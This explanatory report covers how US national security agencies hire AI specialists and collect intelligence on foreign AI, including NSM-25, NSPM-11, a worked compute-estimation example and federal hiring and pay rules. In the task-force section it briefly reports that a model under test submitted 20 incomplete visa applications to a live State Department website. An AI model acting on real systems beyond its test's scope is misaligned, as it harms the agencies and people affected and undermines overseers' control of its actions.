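# How national security agencies hire AI experts and gather intelligence on foreign AI programmes

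## Why security agencies need AI specialists and intelligence on foreign AI

Defence and intelligence agencies in several countries recruit artificial intelligence (AI) specialists and gather intelligence on what other states can do with the technology. An agency needs people who understand how developers build AI systems to judge how advanced a rival's AI is, and most of those people work for companies or universities. In the United States, President Trump ordered both efforts in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to bring in technical staff and directs the country's intelligence chief to give priority to foreign AI. Although the hiring rules and orders are largely public, much of the work and most of its findings are secret, and the memorandum itself requires a classified annex.

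### The agencies

The US intelligence community is a group of 18 agencies, according to its guide, *How The IC Works*. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sets their priorities and oversees their shared budget, but the agencies do most of the spying and analysis. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former head of the US financial markets regulator, as DNI in late July 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director* (2026). Clayton took over a smaller office than his predecessors because the acting director, Bill Pulte, had cut its staff. DiMolfetta's *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (2026) describes a senior official going on leave and officers on loan apparently returning to their home agencies. Evidence on foreign AI is scattered across many agencies, so losing coordinators could do more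 harm here than in a subject that one agency handles alone.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis for the president and other senior officials. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA was replacing its directorates with five centres, including one for China and one for AI. The NSA belongs to the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Nine of the 18 members of the US intelligence community are in that department. The Energy Department's intelligence office can call on scientists at the national laboratories.

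The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the rules for federal hiring, which strongly influence how quickly an agency can appoint an engineer and on what terms. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told OPM to widen the routes by which cybersecurity specialists join through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme.

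The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American and foreign AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the intelligence agencies. It is not an intelligence agency itself, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed it among the bodies that should collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects.

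The body has since been renamed again, to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The older name, CAISI, remains common, including in NIST's own headlines. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists a draft guide from the centre that is open for comment until February 2027.

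### Models, weights, compute and the stack

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the program that uses them. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and test. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026, and CAISI has assessed it. Such releases give analysts unusually direct access to foreign technology. But analysts can't tell from the weights what the training cost or what data it used, and a company may hold back a stronger model.

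Compute is the processing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. The House Science Committee counts remote access to chips as compute, as well as the chips themselves. Remote access matters for intelligence work because a laboratory can rent chips in another country, leaving no new building at home for a satellite to photograph.

The AI stack is all the layers an AI system rests on. The White House definition includes chips, servers, storage, networks, data and its labelling, models, security measures and finished applications. Trump's order to the DNI covers the whole stack, along with foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies. No single kind of expert can cover that range. Someone who can judge the yield of a chip factory may not know whether a published training method would work.

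### Scientific and technical intelligence

Intelligence on foreign AI falls within an older discipline, scientific and technical intelligence. Holmes and Greenlee (2018), in *An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, compare several definitions of it. US military doctrine limits it to foreign science and technology "with warfare potential", especially improvements to weapons. An interagency committee created in 1949 defined it more broadly as intelligence on "scientific potential, activity, and intent". R. V. Jones, the British scientist often called the father of the field, described it as a constant watch for new uses of science in war.

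Holmes and Greenlee prefer the wider reading, and warn that under the narrow one a government will hire too few technical analysts. They have a stake in this, since Holmes was dean of a school that trains such analysts, but their case is persuasive for AI. Analysts can estimate a missile's range from its design, whereas the same general-purpose model may write software and help plan a cyberattack. Governments often most want to know what a laboratory will be able to build next, which is a question about potential and intent.

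People often confuse gathering intelligence on foreign AI with agencies' own use of AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes the CIA turning its digital innovation directorate into a "Directorate of Mission Systems" and opening an office to deal with corporate suppliers. The CIA could make both changes without learning anything more about an AI laboratory in Beijing. Ambiguous terms add to the confusion. In Trump's memorandum, "capability gap" means the difference between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, while analysts of foreign AI use the term for the difference between two countries' best models. The name of the NSA's new AI centre does not make clear whether its staff will study foreign AI, apply AI to the NSA's own work, or do both.

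Scientific and technical intelligence also differs from spying to enrich a company. It exists to inform a government's decisions, whereas a state that steals a model's weights and passes them to a favoured firm wants to own the technology. American rules forbid collecting trade secrets to give US companies a commercial advantage. *What is intelligence*, an archived page from the DNI's office, lists those whom the intelligence community serves by law: the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments, senior commanders and Congress. Companies are not on the list. Still, the purposes overlap. Trump asked for intelligence on foreign AI that threatens "economic security, and strategic competitiveness" as well as national security, and news that Chinese chips had caught up would be worth money to an American chipmaker, whatever the reason for collecting it.

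### One question through the intelligence cycle

Agencies describe their work as a cycle whose main steps are setting priorities, collection, analysis and delivery. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps, and *How The IC Works* adds evaluation as a sixth. In practice, analysts go back to collectors long before a report is finished, but the cycle helps show where agencies need expertise.

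Suppose an official who decides on chip exports asks: could this foreign laboratory train a model ten times larger next year?

**Priority.** Policymakers set the broad priorities, and coordinators in the intelligence community turn their concerns into specific requests for information. Here the request is not yet usable, because "ten times larger" is ambiguous. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is:

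compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Developers who enlarge a model usually want more training text too. The figures below are invented, are well below those of frontier models, and assume that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chips for a 100-day run |
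|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 350 |
| Ten times the parameters, same text | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about 3,500 |
| Ten times the parameters, ten times the text | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | about 35,000 |

So the official's question has at least two meanings, and one requires ten times as many chips as the other. Somebody has to notice this before collectors spend months looking for the wrong thing.

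*How The IC Works* lists six basic types of intelligence collection: human sources, intercepted signals, images, mapping data, the measurement of physical signatures, and open sources such as journals and commercial databases. A site with 35,000 chips might draw about 50 megawatts, including servers and cooling, so analysts could look for a new substation in satellite pictures. A site with 3,500 chips would draw about 5 megawatts and look like many ordinary data centres. Intercepts might reveal a chip order, and a human source might know whether the laboratory's managers intend to build the model at all, which photographs cannot show. Staff then have to translate and sort what comes in, and a translator who does not know the field can easily garble a technical message.

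Suppose the evidence suggests that the laboratory has 20,000 chips at one site. That is too few to train the most demanding version in 100 days, but enough to do it in about 174. If the chips are an older type that runs at half the speed, training takes nearly a year. The analysts also need to know whether the laboratory uses those chips to serve customers, and whether it can find 20 trillion tokens of decent text. The rule of thumb leaves out later phases of training and failed experiments, which can use a lot of compute. The analysts might conclude that the laboratory could probably do it if it used the whole site for the project for half the year. Good analysts would also say how confident they were and what evidence would change their minds.

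**Delivery.** The finished report goes to the official, and perhaps into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary. Readers come back with more questions, and the cycle starts again. A reader who does not know technical terms such as "operations" and "tokens" cannot use a report full of them, but a report that says only "yes" leaves out the conditions the answer depends on. Holmes and Greenlee mention that Robert Cardillo, an agency director, took a Python programming class so that he could talk better with his workforce.

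### What goes wrong without specialists

The example shows how an agency without specialists could ask for the wrong evidence or misread the evidence it has. It could also be misled by a true claim. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the compute formula. A laboratory could therefore announce a model with ten times as many parameters as an earlier one, even though it took no more compute to train. An official might think that export controls on chips had failed, whereas a specialist would ask how many parameters the model uses for each token.

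The best-known precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In 2002 US agencies were trying to explain why Iraq had sought to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Technical experts at the Energy Department thought this unlikely, and Holmes and Greenlee cite them as the people who read the evidence correctly, as the tubes were for conventional rockets. Yet the intelligence community's joint estimate that October adopted the CIA analysts' view and recorded the Energy Department's as a dissent. This is a single case, and people remember it because of how it ended. The government already employed the right experts, but its senior analysts did not give them enough weight, so the case supports a narrower lesson than "hire experts". Holmes and Greenlee add that technical officers rarely reach the top posts, where they could press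 such a point.

AI specialists also depend on intelligence. An engineer without access to secret reporting has to rely mostly on what a foreign laboratory chooses to publish, and may assume that its staff work as people do at home. For example, an engineer used to plentiful chips could underrate a team that has learned to manage with few. Domestic expertise also covers only part of the world's research. The National Academies' *Leveraging the Global S&T Community* (2022) put the American share of global research and development funding, across all fields, at about 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for Asia.

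It is hard to tell from public sources whether agencies have enough such people. Holmes and Greenlee wrote in 2018 that the number of scientific and technical analysts and collectors had shrunk since the Cold War, while the number of subjects they covered had grown. They based this on conversations with colleagues rather than a count. The obstacles they named were weak incentives to join and stay, uncompetitive salaries and slow security clearances (the official checks people must pass before seeing classified information).

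## What governments have ordered their agencies to do

Six years after Holmes and Greenlee described those obstacles, President Biden ordered agencies to tackle them in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024. President Trump released his AI Action Plan in July 2025 and replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in June 2026. These three documents contain the main public instructions on AI staff and foreign AI. Although they sound similar, Biden's published order on intelligence concerned foreign spies who target American AI companies, while Trump's instructions mainly concern foreign AI itself.

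### Biden's 2024 memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. According to a White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum made collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority". The memorandum's published text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), is more cautious. It gave the DNI's office and National Security Council staff 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies identify foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries such as chipmaking.

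Biden publicly ordered a review, and his officials announced its result on the same day. The memorandum's classified annex may have settled the ranking, or the officials may have taken the outcome for granted. The 90 days allowed for the review ended on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office, and it is unclear whether anyone finished it.

Biden's staff worried mainly about theft. The memorandum lists the methods that foreign states have used to acquire American science, including research partnerships, investments, insiders, hacking, and legal pressure such as rules that force a company to hand over technology. The staff were especially concerned about what they called critical technical artifacts, information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. A model's weights are the obvious example, because a thief who copies them gets the product of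 the whole training run without paying for it.

The published text contains no order to collect intelligence on foreign AI laboratories. Its closest equivalents are two economic studies that Biden requested, one of the AI job market in the United States and overseas, and one of the competitive advantages of the American AI industry. Economists could do much of both from public data. However, according to the fact sheet, the memorandum includes "actions to track and counter adversary development and use of AI", and the published text contains little about tracking adversaries' AI. If such an order exists, it is most likely in the annex, which covers countering adversaries' use of AI. Agencies could also have been watching foreign laboratories under older priorities, without a new order from the president.

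Biden was more specific about staff. He told the main security departments and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring policies, identify financial, organisational and security obstacles, and use "all available authorities", including faster security clearances. He also had the agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group, which had to set up a committee on AI talent and write common hiring procedures. Agencies had to report to the president annually on all their tasks for at least five years, with separate reports from the CIA and the NSA. The hiring was meant to help agencies adopt AI, and the text does not mention analysts of foreign AI.

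### The AI Action Plan

Under the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, agencies should collect and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter to national security. NSM-25 contains no such public instruction. The plan assigns the work to CAISI, the intelligence community, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office. Many of the plan's other recommendations begin by naming a lead agency, but this one has no lead agency or deadline.

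The recommendation is in the plan's section on the slow adoption of AI by American organisations. The recommendation just before it is that the defence department and the intelligence community keep comparing how widely American, competing and hostile security establishments use AI tools. Such a comparison is a poor guide to foreign laboratories, because a military can be slow to adopt good models from its own country's companies, or can use mediocre ones heavily.

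The plan kept the concern with spies, recommending that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help American developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that required Biden's staff to write NSM-25, but he left the memorandum in force until June 2026, so agencies had both documents to follow for more than ten months.

The plan proposes a staff exchange programme through which agencies could quickly lend each other data scientists and software engineers. This could put scarce specialists where they are most useful, but it would not bring more of them into government.

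### NSPM-11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. Most of it is about getting American security agencies to adopt AI faster, and the order on foreign AI is a single clause, section 4(e). In that clause, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" across the AI stack, as well as foreign uses of AI and foreign "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness.

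This priority is much broader than the Action Plan's "foreign frontier AI projects", and its limits are unclear. The words "that pose a threat" may apply to everything on the list or only to governance and policies. Under the second reading, a harmless Brazilian app for reading X-rays is as much a priority as a Chinese training run. Under either reading, a European law that raised costs for American developers could arguably count as a threat to "strategic competitiveness". Trump also told the Secretary of State to write a strategy for sharing findings with allies, though the priority could also cover some of those allies' own AI policies. It is too broad to help collectors much in choosing what to look at, and the DNI still has to rank the subjects within it.

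The clause improves on the Action Plan in one respect, because it makes one official responsible. But Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI, and CAISI does not appear in the text. Judging by the public documents, CAISI's role in gathering intelligence on foreign AI still rests on a recommendation from 2025.

In Section 5(a), also one sentence long, Trump directed agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, along with new recruitment programmes from OPM and other agencies, to bring in technical AI talent faster. He created no new authority and set no target for the number of hires. The section is titled "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", so a manager could comply fully by hiring engineers to install chatbots. The published text does not link this hiring to the intelligence work in Section 4(e), although that work depends heavily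 on it.

Neither clause has a deadline, while many of those around them do.

| Section | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3(d) | Issue a classified annex | September 3, 2026 |
| 4(b) | Plan agencies' access to advanced computing | September 3, 2026 |
| 4(c) | Form partnerships with companies to protect American AI | October 3, 2026 |
| **4(e)** | **Prioritise intelligence on foreign AI** | **None** |
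| **5(a)** | **Use special hiring and pay authorities** | **None** |
| 5(b) | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | October 3, 2026 |
| 5(c) | Develop and introduce an AI curriculum for security staff | October 3, 2026 |
| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | October 3, 2026 |

Collection and hiring may have no deadlines because they are ongoing, whereas an annex or a curriculum can be finished. Trump could still have asked for a first report by a certain date, as Biden did. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably ended the yearly progress reports, and the published text of NSPM-11 does not require similar reports on foreign intelligence or hiring. Outsiders cannot go to court to make agencies act, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

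NSPM-11 says only that the annex will address "sensitive national security issues". If the White House kept to its own timetable, the annex has existed since early September 2026. It could contain details missing from the public text, such as target countries, dates or a role for CAISI, so Trump may have ordered more than the published clauses show.

The administration has not drawn attention to the part of the memorandum on foreign AI. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, covers faster purchasing, new computing facilities and the reserve of experts, but not intelligence on foreign AI. It justifies replacing NSM-25 on the grounds that the older memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. Biden's officials, by contrast, featured their intelligence priority prominently. This difference in publicity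 is weak evidence about what agencies actually do, because a government has good reasons to keep quiet about whom it is watching.

### Watching spies and watching laboratories

Biden's published order on collection dealt with counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spying. Section 4(e) deals with rivals' technology, which is the subject of scientific and technical intelligence.

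Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of an American model and gives them to a laboratory at home. A counterintelligence officer wants to know how the thieves got in, who helped them and which company they will try next, and may need to warn that company within hours. An analyst of foreign AI wants to know what the laboratory can now do that it could not do last month, including whether it has enough chips to run the model for many users and whether its engineers can improve the model or only use it as it is. The analyst's report may take weeks and goes to officials who decide on matters such as export controls.

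Investigators and network defence specialists can do most of the work of watching spies, and the government has employed both for decades. An order to watch laboratories puts more strain on recruitment because it requires people who have trained large models or designed chips, whom agencies struggle to hire.

The two also inform each other. What a foreign service tries to steal suggests what its country's laboratories lack. If hackers stop looking for chip designs and start looking for training methods, the chip shortage may have eased, or the hackers may just have new managers. Conversely, when a laboratory improves faster than its chips and staff can explain, analysts have a reason to ask counterintelligence officers whether it had help.

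Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between the two. A company may need no spies to do it, only many accounts with an American developer. Trump treated it as a defensive matter. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which has a 120-day deadline, covers partnerships with willing American companies to protect their technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks", and allows agencies to share threat intelligence with them and help vet their employees. However, the published text of NSPM-11 contains no direct successor to Biden's order to improve intelligence on the spies themselves.

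### How an order becomes work

Before a president's order changes what analysts work on, the DNI's staff have to translate it into rankings. Biden named the two documents in which they do this, the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The framework pairs subjects with countries and other actors, and ranks the pairs. Agencies then use the ranks to decide how to divide their collectors' and analysts' time.

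Ranks matter because capacity is limited. A satellite can photograph only so many sites in a day, and a linguist translating messages about a chip factory has less time for messages about missiles. Unless budgets grow, raising foreign AI in the framework lowers something else. Biden's order told officials to review the framework. Trump told the DNI to "prioritize" foreign AI but did not mention the framework, a rank or a subject that should get a lower priority. Setting priorities is the DNI's job, so Jay Clayton can presumably make the change, although he has a smaller staff than his predecessors. The rankings are secret, so the public cannot check whether he has done so. It is also unclear whether the 2024 priority on spies is still in place, because a rank in the framework could remain after the memorandum that prompted it no longer applies.

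NSPM-11 provides no funds, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The administration had already requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, for fiscal 2027. It disclosed that figure on April 21, 2026, six weeks before Trump signed NSPM-11, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The previous year's request was the same, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Unless the 2027 request already allowed for the new priority, agencies have to pay for it out of something else or wait for a later budget. How much of the $81.9 billion goes to work on foreign AI is classified.

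Congress directs the agencies mainly through the intelligence authorisation act, which it tries to pass every year. The act authorises spending on intelligence and sets rules for the agencies, while separate appropriations acts supply the money. Much of the act is secret. The Senate committee puts its detailed spending figures in a classified schedule, which has the legal status of public law. Only Congress can repeal an act, so it is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum such as NSM-25, which Trump ended with one sentence less than 20 months after Biden signed it.

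The House passed the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on December 10, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). Trump signed the defence bill into law later that month. In his statement on the vote, Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, highlighted new powers to counter drones.

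Two competing bills cover fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 in May, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Several of its sections relate to tasks in the presidential orders. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a technology fellowship in the intelligence community and a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department, which administers chip export controls. It would also make countering hostile foreign cyber actors a national intelligence priority, so Congress would be setting a counterintelligence priority by law instead of leaving it to the president.

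The House committee approved its own bill on July 20, after Trump had signed NSPM-11. Crawford said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The provisions reporters highlighted mostly concern the agencies' own use of AI. The bill would establish a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), and would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models in collection and cyber operations, according to ExecutiveGov. It would also make it clearer how agencies pay for open-source intelligence, which could help with intelligence on foreign laboratories because AI developers publish an unusual amount about their work.

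By late July, neither bill had got further than committee approval. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, before any of this can become law. The obvious route is to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Congress did in 2025.

### The Clayton task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would also lead a new AI task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's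 responsibility for them, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The 120 days began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). They therefore end around February 12, 2027.

The task force's work so far has been about American companies, although it seems well placed to deal with foreign intelligence and hiring because the DNI and the head of OPM are both in charge. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described Clayton's new role as leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. According to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*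 (Reuters, 2026), Kupor's committee deals with critical infrastructure, Ferguson's with law enforcement and Michael's with reporting and response, so none of them has hiring or foreign AI as its subject. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models.

The arrangement could affect intelligence on foreign AI in two ways. It could leave Clayton less time for the subject, because he must now fit domestic AI policy, itself a large subject, alongside the work of 18 agencies. But his committees may also give those agencies useful information. Michael has to design a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Quick reports would give counterintelligence officers a better chance of finding out who was responsible. They would be less useful for judging a foreign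 laboratory's progress, unless the intruders took something it could use.

The task force has yet to report on AI's risks, but it has announced several smaller steps. In October it told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It did so after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. On October 16, the day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on preparing for such incidents.

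On December 3, the leaders of the task force and of the AI companies set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord the companies had signed at the White House. They agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

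## Special hiring and pay rules for staff

In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities but did not list them. Congress has created these authorities one at a time since the 1940s, usually for particular agencies or jobs. A hiring authority lets an agency hire faster by skipping steps in the usual process, while a pay authority lets it offer a higher salary. An agency with only one of the two may still lose engineers because its offers are too low or too late.

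### An ordinary federal hire

Most federal civilian jobs are in the competitive service, where the public can apply and agencies must choose under rules that Congress wrote. The excepted service covers jobs outside those rules. An ordinary hire in the competitive service goes roughly like this:

1. The manager describes the job, and personnel staff give it an occupation and a grade, which largely determine the pay.
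2. The agency advertises the job on USAJOBS, the federal jobs website, and gives priority to certain federal employees who have lost their posts.
3. Personnel staff reject applicants who lack the minimum qualifications.
4. They score or sort the remaining applicants and rank them.
5. They give eligible military veterans preference in the ranking.
6. The manager chooses from the top of the list. The traditional "rule of three" allowed a choice among only the three highest-ranked applicants.
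7. The chosen applicant passes a background check, starts work and serves a year's probation.

Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, a week longer than OPM's target, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by Starr, OPM's chief information officer. Jobs that involve secrets can take far longer to fill, because the highest clearances can take from six months to over a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. No authority described here waives those clearances.

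Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argue in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that these rules began as a defence against favouritism and now mainly cause delay. They wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. The rules do cause delay, but favouritism is still a risk, and a greater one in intelligence agencies because outsiders can rarely see whom they hire.

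Pay in an ordinary job follows the General Schedule, a table of 15 grades. Salaries on it cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior officials. Congress also uses that scale to cap pay in many special pay laws. OPM's *Rates of Basic Pay for the Executive Schedule (EX)* (2026) lists level I at $253,100, level II at $228,000 and level IV at $197,200. A small number of posts for senior scientists and specialists pay up to level II.

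### Direct hire

Direct-hire authority lets an agency advertise a job and appoint any qualified applicant, without ranking applicants, giving preference to veterans or applying the rule of three. The agency must still consider displaced employees and check the recruit's qualifications and background, and the recruit still serves a year's probation. OPM grants the authority when it finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need.

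OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* lists the current grants of that authority. One for AI jobs dates from December 29, 2023, and runs until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. OPM issued it to support Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and it remains in force after that order ended. It covers grades 9 to 15 in four occupations, including computer scientists and computer engineers who work on AI. It also covers programme analysts, but only if their work involves designing and developing AI systems. An analyst who studies foreign laboratories but doesn't build AI systems might not qualify. A separate grant covers data scientists and mathematicians, among others.

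The authority is of little use to the CIA or the NSA, because it applies only to the competitive service and their jobs are in the excepted service. It is more useful to civilian bodies such as CAISI. Salvador and colleagues found that agencies often use it when they advertise technical AI jobs, but they consider attracting good candidates a greater problem than selecting them.

On June 2, 2026, OPM had 3,529 qualified people ready for agencies to hire, 1,829 of them in technology (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). So agencies do not face a general shortage of technologists, but the pool covers everything from software to IT support, and few people anywhere have trained a frontier model.

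### Agencies with their own personnel systems

The CIA has hired outside the ordinary civil service rules since the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. The defence department's intelligence agencies share a newer arrangement, the Defense Civilian Intelligence Personnel System. These agencies include the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps. Congress let the defence secretary create and fill intelligence posts and set their pay without following other laws on federal appointments, although the secretary must consider whether eligible veterans are available. The agencies therefore do not need a ranked list of candidates or a finding of shortage from OPM, and most of their appointments have no end date.

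US intelligence agencies have less freedom over pay. *Special pay authority for science, technology, engineering, or mathematics positions*, section 3049a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows the head of each agency to raise salaries for technical jobs. It generally limits the increase to 30 percent above the job's normal maximum and caps pay at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the same $197,200 that limits ordinary pay. The special rates can therefore bring a young engineer to the ceiling years earlier, but they cannot raise the pay of an experienced one who has already reached it.

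An exception for cyber staff lets the NSA pay them up to level II, and pay people whom its director certifies by name up to the vice president's official salary, which the Federal Register (2026) gives as $292,300. The law limits how many people can receive these rates. An expert on foreign AI would qualify only if their work was part of the agency's cyber mission. Testing whether a Chinese model can write hacking tools might count, but estimating how many chips a laboratory owns probably would not.

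The Cyber Excepted Service is the defence department's system for civilian cyber staff. It sets aside other laws on appointments, job classification and pay, though the secretary must still consider veterans. Recruits face three years' probation, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, compared with one year in the competitive service. They also have no automatic right to move into the competitive service. A USAJOBS advertisement for a post supporting White House communications warned that it gave no right to convert to a competitive job. The Department of War's *Cyber Excepted Service (CES) Personnel System* lists among the system's users the Defense Information Systems Agency and US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks.

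For years the level IV ceiling limited the pay this system could offer. An older pay table in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Excepted Service Targeted Local Market Supplement* added between 48 and 58 percent to salaries in grades 13 to 15, but capped every salary at $191,900. Ten of the 12 pay steps in grade 15 came to exactly that amount, so an employee could move up through most of the grade without getting a raise.

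Congress changed the system in section 1113 of the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025. The section added jobs elsewhere in the department that support Cyber Command, plus up to 500 other highly skilled cyber posts, and updated the pay rules, according to the law firm Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. A separate House bill from the same month, the *Cyber Talent Development and Recruitment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), includes the same 500 posts and caps pay at 150 percent of level I, or $379,650 at 2026 rates. Section 1113 closely resembles that bill, so it probably sets the same ceiling. That ceiling would matter because the other authorities that pay this much mostly offer fixed terms.

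### Experts on fixed terms

The defence department can appoint "highly qualified experts" without following the usual appointment rules. The U.S. Code's *Attracting highly qualified experts* requires recruits to come from outside the civil service and the uniformed services, so the department cannot use this route to keep an engineer it already employs. An expert can serve up to five years, plus one more for national security reasons, and the department can have no more than 2,500 at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *Attracting Highly Qualified Experts*. Basic pay can reach $228,000, the maximum for senior specialists, plus an addition for expensive areas.

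Five defence bodies can pay much more. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* lets them offer salaries of up to 150 percent of the vice president's pay, or $438,450 at the official 2026 rate. A freeze has held down what the vice president and some senior political appointees receive, but OPM's *Updated Guidance Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials* notes that it does not affect the official rates.

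The five bodies have 250 such posts between them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, has 140, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, has 35. The Office of Strategic Capital has 30, but they are for experts in finance and investment. Appointments last up to four years, and most of the bodies can extend them by up to two more years.

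None of the five is an intelligence agency. The same law gives Cyber Command ten posts, which pay no more than $228,000, and the NGA seven. The law states no pay ceiling for up to two NGA managers, which looks like a drafting mistake. The office responsible for AI across the defence department once had five posts of its own, but that authority expired at the end of 2024, and the U.S. Code showed no renewal as of June 2026. Congress has reserved its best pay for people who develop, buy and finance technology, and has largely left out analysts of foreign technology.

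### Critical-position pay

Critical-position pay raises the salary for a post without changing how the agency fills it. After consulting the White House budget office, OPM can approve it for a post that needs extremely high expertise and is critical to an important mission. The agency must also need the extra money to recruit or keep an exceptionally well-qualified person. Congress allows at most 800 such posts across government.

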